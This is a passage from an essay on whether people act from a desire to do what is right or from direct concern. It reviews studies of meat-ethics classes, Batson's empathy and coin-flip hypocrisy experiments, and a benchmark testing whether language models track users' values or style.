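| 2023 study, taught about meat with the film | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| 2023 study, taught about meat without the film | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| 2023 study, not taking the courses | 52.0% | 53.0% |

The fall in the last group to study meat, which didn't see the film, could be due to chance. Across purchases of every size, that group's share fell from 30% to 25%, a barely statistically significant drop.

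Diana and Rosa would buy less meat if the lesson convinced them. Deirdre might too, because Rachels combines a moral claim with facts about farms. A student who has always hated cruelty to animals but has never thought about where her lunch comes from could learn those facts and buy less meat without changing any underived moral belief. The students answered questions about whether eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, whether they planned to avoid it and whether they should feel guilty about it, but not about how much they thought the animals suffered, so we can't tell how many were like her.

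In another experiment, a largely factual lesson had an effect of similar size. Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that Jalil and colleagues taught economics students at Occidental College about the effects of meat production on the climate and the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Meat fell from about 58% to 54% of these students' purchases right after the lesson. Some of them may have bought less meat only for the sake of their own health.

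### Opinions and lunches

Students' belief that eating meat is wrong was only weakly linked to how much of it they bought. If many students were like Diana, one would expect those who held this belief to buy much less meat. In the 2020 study, the correlation between a student's agreement that eating meat is unethical and the share of meat in her later purchases was −0.13, so differences in opinion accounted for less than 2% of the variation in purchases. In the 2023 study, 35% of the larger purchases by students who agreed contained meat, compared with 50% for those who didn't.

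This is poor evidence against Diana, though, because enough pleasure can outweigh a desire to do what is right, as with Martha's steak. Some students may also have ticked "agree" to please the researchers, without holding the moral beliefs they then seemed to ignore.

The comparison is also between different students, but the test needs to compare each student with her earlier self. Someone who has never eaten much meat may find it easy to call meat-eating wrong, and that alone would produce a correlation between students' views and their diets. To learn about motives, we would need to know whether the students who changed their minds were the ones who changed what they ate for lunch.

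The film made no detectable difference to what students said. Afterwards, 51% of students in the film groups and 56% in the other groups agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical. When teaching assistants invited everyone to pledge anonymously to avoid such meat for 24 hours, 36% of students in the film groups and 41% in the others did so. Yet meat purchases seemed to fall further in the film groups. If that difference is real, the film changed what students bought without changing their moral opinions any further. It may have awakened a direct concern for animals or just put students off ham, and neither would be a desire to do what is right.

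However, the samples are too small to rely on. With the film, the share of larger purchases containing meat could plausibly have fallen by anywhere from 7 to 22 percentage points. Without it, the change could have been anything from a fall of 11 points to a rise of about 5. Schwitzgebel and colleagues calculate that they had only about an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one they found in 2020.

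According to Scientific American, Schwitzgebel suspected after the first study that social influence had the largest effect and rational argument the smallest, while Cokelet and Singer thought reason might have played a bigger part. All the teaching assistants who taught about meat in that study were vegetarians, but most of those in the second study were not. In the second study, purchases fell by a similar amount whether or not a student's teaching assistant was vegetarian, so the effect does not seem to require a vegetarian teacher. Students may also have copied each other. One teaching assistant reported that a student stood up and announced that they would take the pledge, which seemed to encourage others.

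Students are less likely to have bought less meat to impress their teachers, at least in the first study, because nobody had told them that researchers would look at their receipts. This resembles the condition in Kelman's experiment in which the speaker would never see the students' answers. But friends at the same table could see what was on the meat-buying students' trays.

The lesson on charity would not have helped separate the motives, because it doesn't seem to have convinced anyone. Students who took it were no more critical of spending on luxuries than students who took the lesson on meat, and they were less inclined to say they would avoid such spending.

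In the meat groups, the fall in purchases seems to have lasted at least several weeks. But nobody retracted the lesson, so we can't tell from this how long a new value outlasts the belief behind it.

### Empathy for one child on a waiting list

In *Immorality from Empathy-Induced Altruism* (1995), the psychologist C. Daniel Batson and colleagues tested whether people who felt empathy for one particular person would still act on a principle of justice. The researchers led some participants in each experiment to feel this empathy. In one experiment, participants acted as supervisors and assigned tasks to workers. In another, participants could move a child called Sheri Summers off a waiting list and into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of other children.

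Participants without this empathy tended to follow the principle of justice, while those who felt it were significantly more likely to favour the person they felt for. In the task experiment, participants who had shown favouritism agreed with everyone else that it was less fair and less moral, so they had not adopted a moral view that excused their choice. Batson and colleagues report this finding for the supervisors, so people who moved Sheri may have judged their own choice differently.

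The model from earlier sections can show how empathy might have this effect. Suppose moving Sheri up the list helps her by one unit, harms the child she overtakes by one unit, and reduces fairness by one unit. Deirdre gives each child's welfare a weight of 4 and fairness a weight of 3. The move scores 4 − 4 − 3 = −3, so Deirdre leaves Sheri where she is. If empathy doubles the weight Deirdre gives to Sheri's welfare, the move scores 8 − 4 − 3 = 1, and Deirdre moves her up.

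A pure de dicto agent who thought this favouritism wrong would have no direct concern to outweigh her judgement. Ideal Rosa would not have one either, because her concerns always match what she judges important. The supervisors' favouritism therefore fits someone with a direct concern that her moral beliefs do not control. Huck Finn also has such a concern, although his moral belief was mistaken and the supervisors' may well have been correct.

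But participants who moved Sheri may still have wanted to do what is right, with empathy the stronger motive on that occasion. Suppose someone shares the moral view in the example, has a desire to do what is right with a strength of 1, and feels an extra concern for Sheri worth 4 points. She scores moving Sheri at (1 × −3) + 4 = 1 and moves her. If her desire to do what is right had a strength of 2, the score would be (2 × −3) + 4 = −2 and she would leave the list unchanged.

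The participants who did follow the principle of justice are just as hard to classify. Diana would follow it because it is right, and a Deirdre who cares about fairness for its own sake would follow it too. Learning about Sheri's troubles may also have led some participants to think she needed help more than the other children, and they might then have moved her for reasons of justice.

Researchers still disagree about how far thinking and feeling compete in such cases. In *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) hold that the two go together. That view would fit any of the three agents, since Deirdre can reason carefully about which charity relieves the most suffering, and Diana can feel strongly about doing the right thing. Even if reasoning predicts who makes large sacrifices for strangers, researchers would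 still need to know whether those people would stop if their moral beliefs changed.

### A coin flip behind closed doors

A person who only wants to seem moral differs from all three agents but can easily pass for Diana. Batson's group looked for such people in a series of experiments that began with *In a Very Different Voice* (1997). Each participant had to divide two tasks, one attractive and one dull, between themselves and someone else. In the first study, which did not mention morality, 16 of the 20 participants gave themselves the attractive task, but only one said afterwards that this was moral.

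In the next study, the researchers suggested flipping a coin. Ten of the 20 participants did so, and nine of those ten ended up with the better task. If all ten had followed a fair coin, the chance of at least nine winning would have been about 1%, so some of them almost certainly ignored the result. About five would have won honestly, so about four probably cheated, though the totals don't show which ones.

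Sie (2015), in *Moral Hypocrisy and Acting for Reasons*, describes what happened when the researchers varied the set-up. Participants never met the other person, who would not find out that anyone had chosen, and the better task came with a raffle ticket that might win them $30. They rated the morality of their choice from 1 to 9:

- People who took the better task after flipping the coin gave themselves an average of 7.11, while those who took it without flipping gave themselves 3.56.
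- Labelling the sides of the coin, so that nobody could be confused about who had won, did not reduce the cheating. By watching in secret, the researchers found that people who flipped the coin and ignored it still rated themselves at 5.56, against 3.89 for those who never flipped.
- When participants expected the other person to learn how they had decided, 80% used the coin, but they kept the better task just as often.
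- With a mirror in the room, those who flipped the coin no longer won more often than chance would predict.

In *Moral masquerades* (2008), Batson concludes that he and his colleagues found little evidence of "moral integrity", a motive to actually be moral, and considerable evidence of "moral hypocrisy", a motive to appear moral and still get the benefit. He describes integrity as a desire to uphold some moral principle, such as fairness. Diana could have that desire because upholding the principle is right, and Deirdre because she cares about fairness in itself. The experiments therefore distinguish both women from the hypocrite but not from each other.

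Hypocrisy explains the cheating well, because a person who wanted only the better task would have no reason to flip the coin. But someone who cared about fairness could also flip it and then cheat. Suppose the better task is worth 4 points to Diana, and giving the other person an equal chance is worth 3. Flipping the coin halves her chance of getting the better task, a loss of 2 points, so she flips. If she loses, keeping to the result would mean giving up all 4 points, so she takes the better task anyway. A Deirdre who cared about fairness to the same degree would do the same. Either would flip only if she failed to foresee that she would cheat, since otherwise she would see that the flip gave the other person no chance.

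This alternative fits another result that Sie reports. When poor performance could lead to electric shocks, only 30% of participants used the coin, and everyone took the better task. A sincere but limited concern for fairness could be outweighed by the risk of shocks. The alternative explains less well why those who cheated felt better about themselves than those who never flipped, or why people used the coin more when someone would hear about it. Some participants probably wanted to look fair, perhaps even to themselves.

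Sie doubts that the participants did anything wrong. She imagines someone who kneels to help a stranger pick up spilled groceries and sees an expensive bracelet within reach. If a second helper kneels at the same moment and sees it too, giving both an equal chance at it seems fair. If the second helper arrives later, the first was lucky. A participant whom the experimenters picked to assign the tasks may think she was lucky in the same way, and a low rating may mean only that she could have been more generous.

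If Sie is right, we can learn little about moral motivation from the 16 people who took the better task, since Diana might have taken it too. Her objection is weaker for the people who chose a fair procedure and then ignored it. Even for them, she prefers a kinder explanation, that they care so much about morality that they deceive themselves about their motives. She also points out that the groups were often small and estimates that at most a quarter of the participants cheated with the coin.

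### Separating values from style in language models

Being fair and looking fair usually lead to the same choice, but the private coin flip let participants look fair without being fair. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, applied a similar idea to large language models. They showed each model a series of choices by a user and asked it to predict the user's next choice. In the series, a moral value always went with a superficial preference. For example, a user might always prefer a formal assistant that avoids harm to an informal one that promotes justice. The test question then swapped the styles, so the model had to predict whether the user would prefer an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that promotes justice.

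The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta and collected more than 100,000 answers. On average, the models predicted only 30% of the time that the user would follow the value. Every model scored below the 50% that guessing would produce. Telling the models explicitly to go by the underlying value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. All nine date from April 2025 or earlier, so current models may score differently.

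Giving the models more examples made almost no difference. They followed the value 31% of the time after five examples and 30% after forty. This is unsurprising, because the value and the style pointed to the same option in every example, so the fortieth was no better than the first at showing which one the user cared about. A model that guesses "formal" has therefore not misread the evidence. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the choice that fits the value is not always reasonable, and they suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw scores.

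The benchmark doesn't test whether anyone cares about rightness as such. The models were predicting someone else's choices, so their answers don't show what the models would choose or why. Even a model with a perfect score would only have worked out that the user wants to avoid harm. Diana might want that because she thinks it right, and Deirdre because she cares about the people who would suffer. To tell these motives apart, the benchmark would need examples from a user who always avoids harm and always believes that this is right, and a test question set after she has changed her mind about what is right while the facts have stayed the same.
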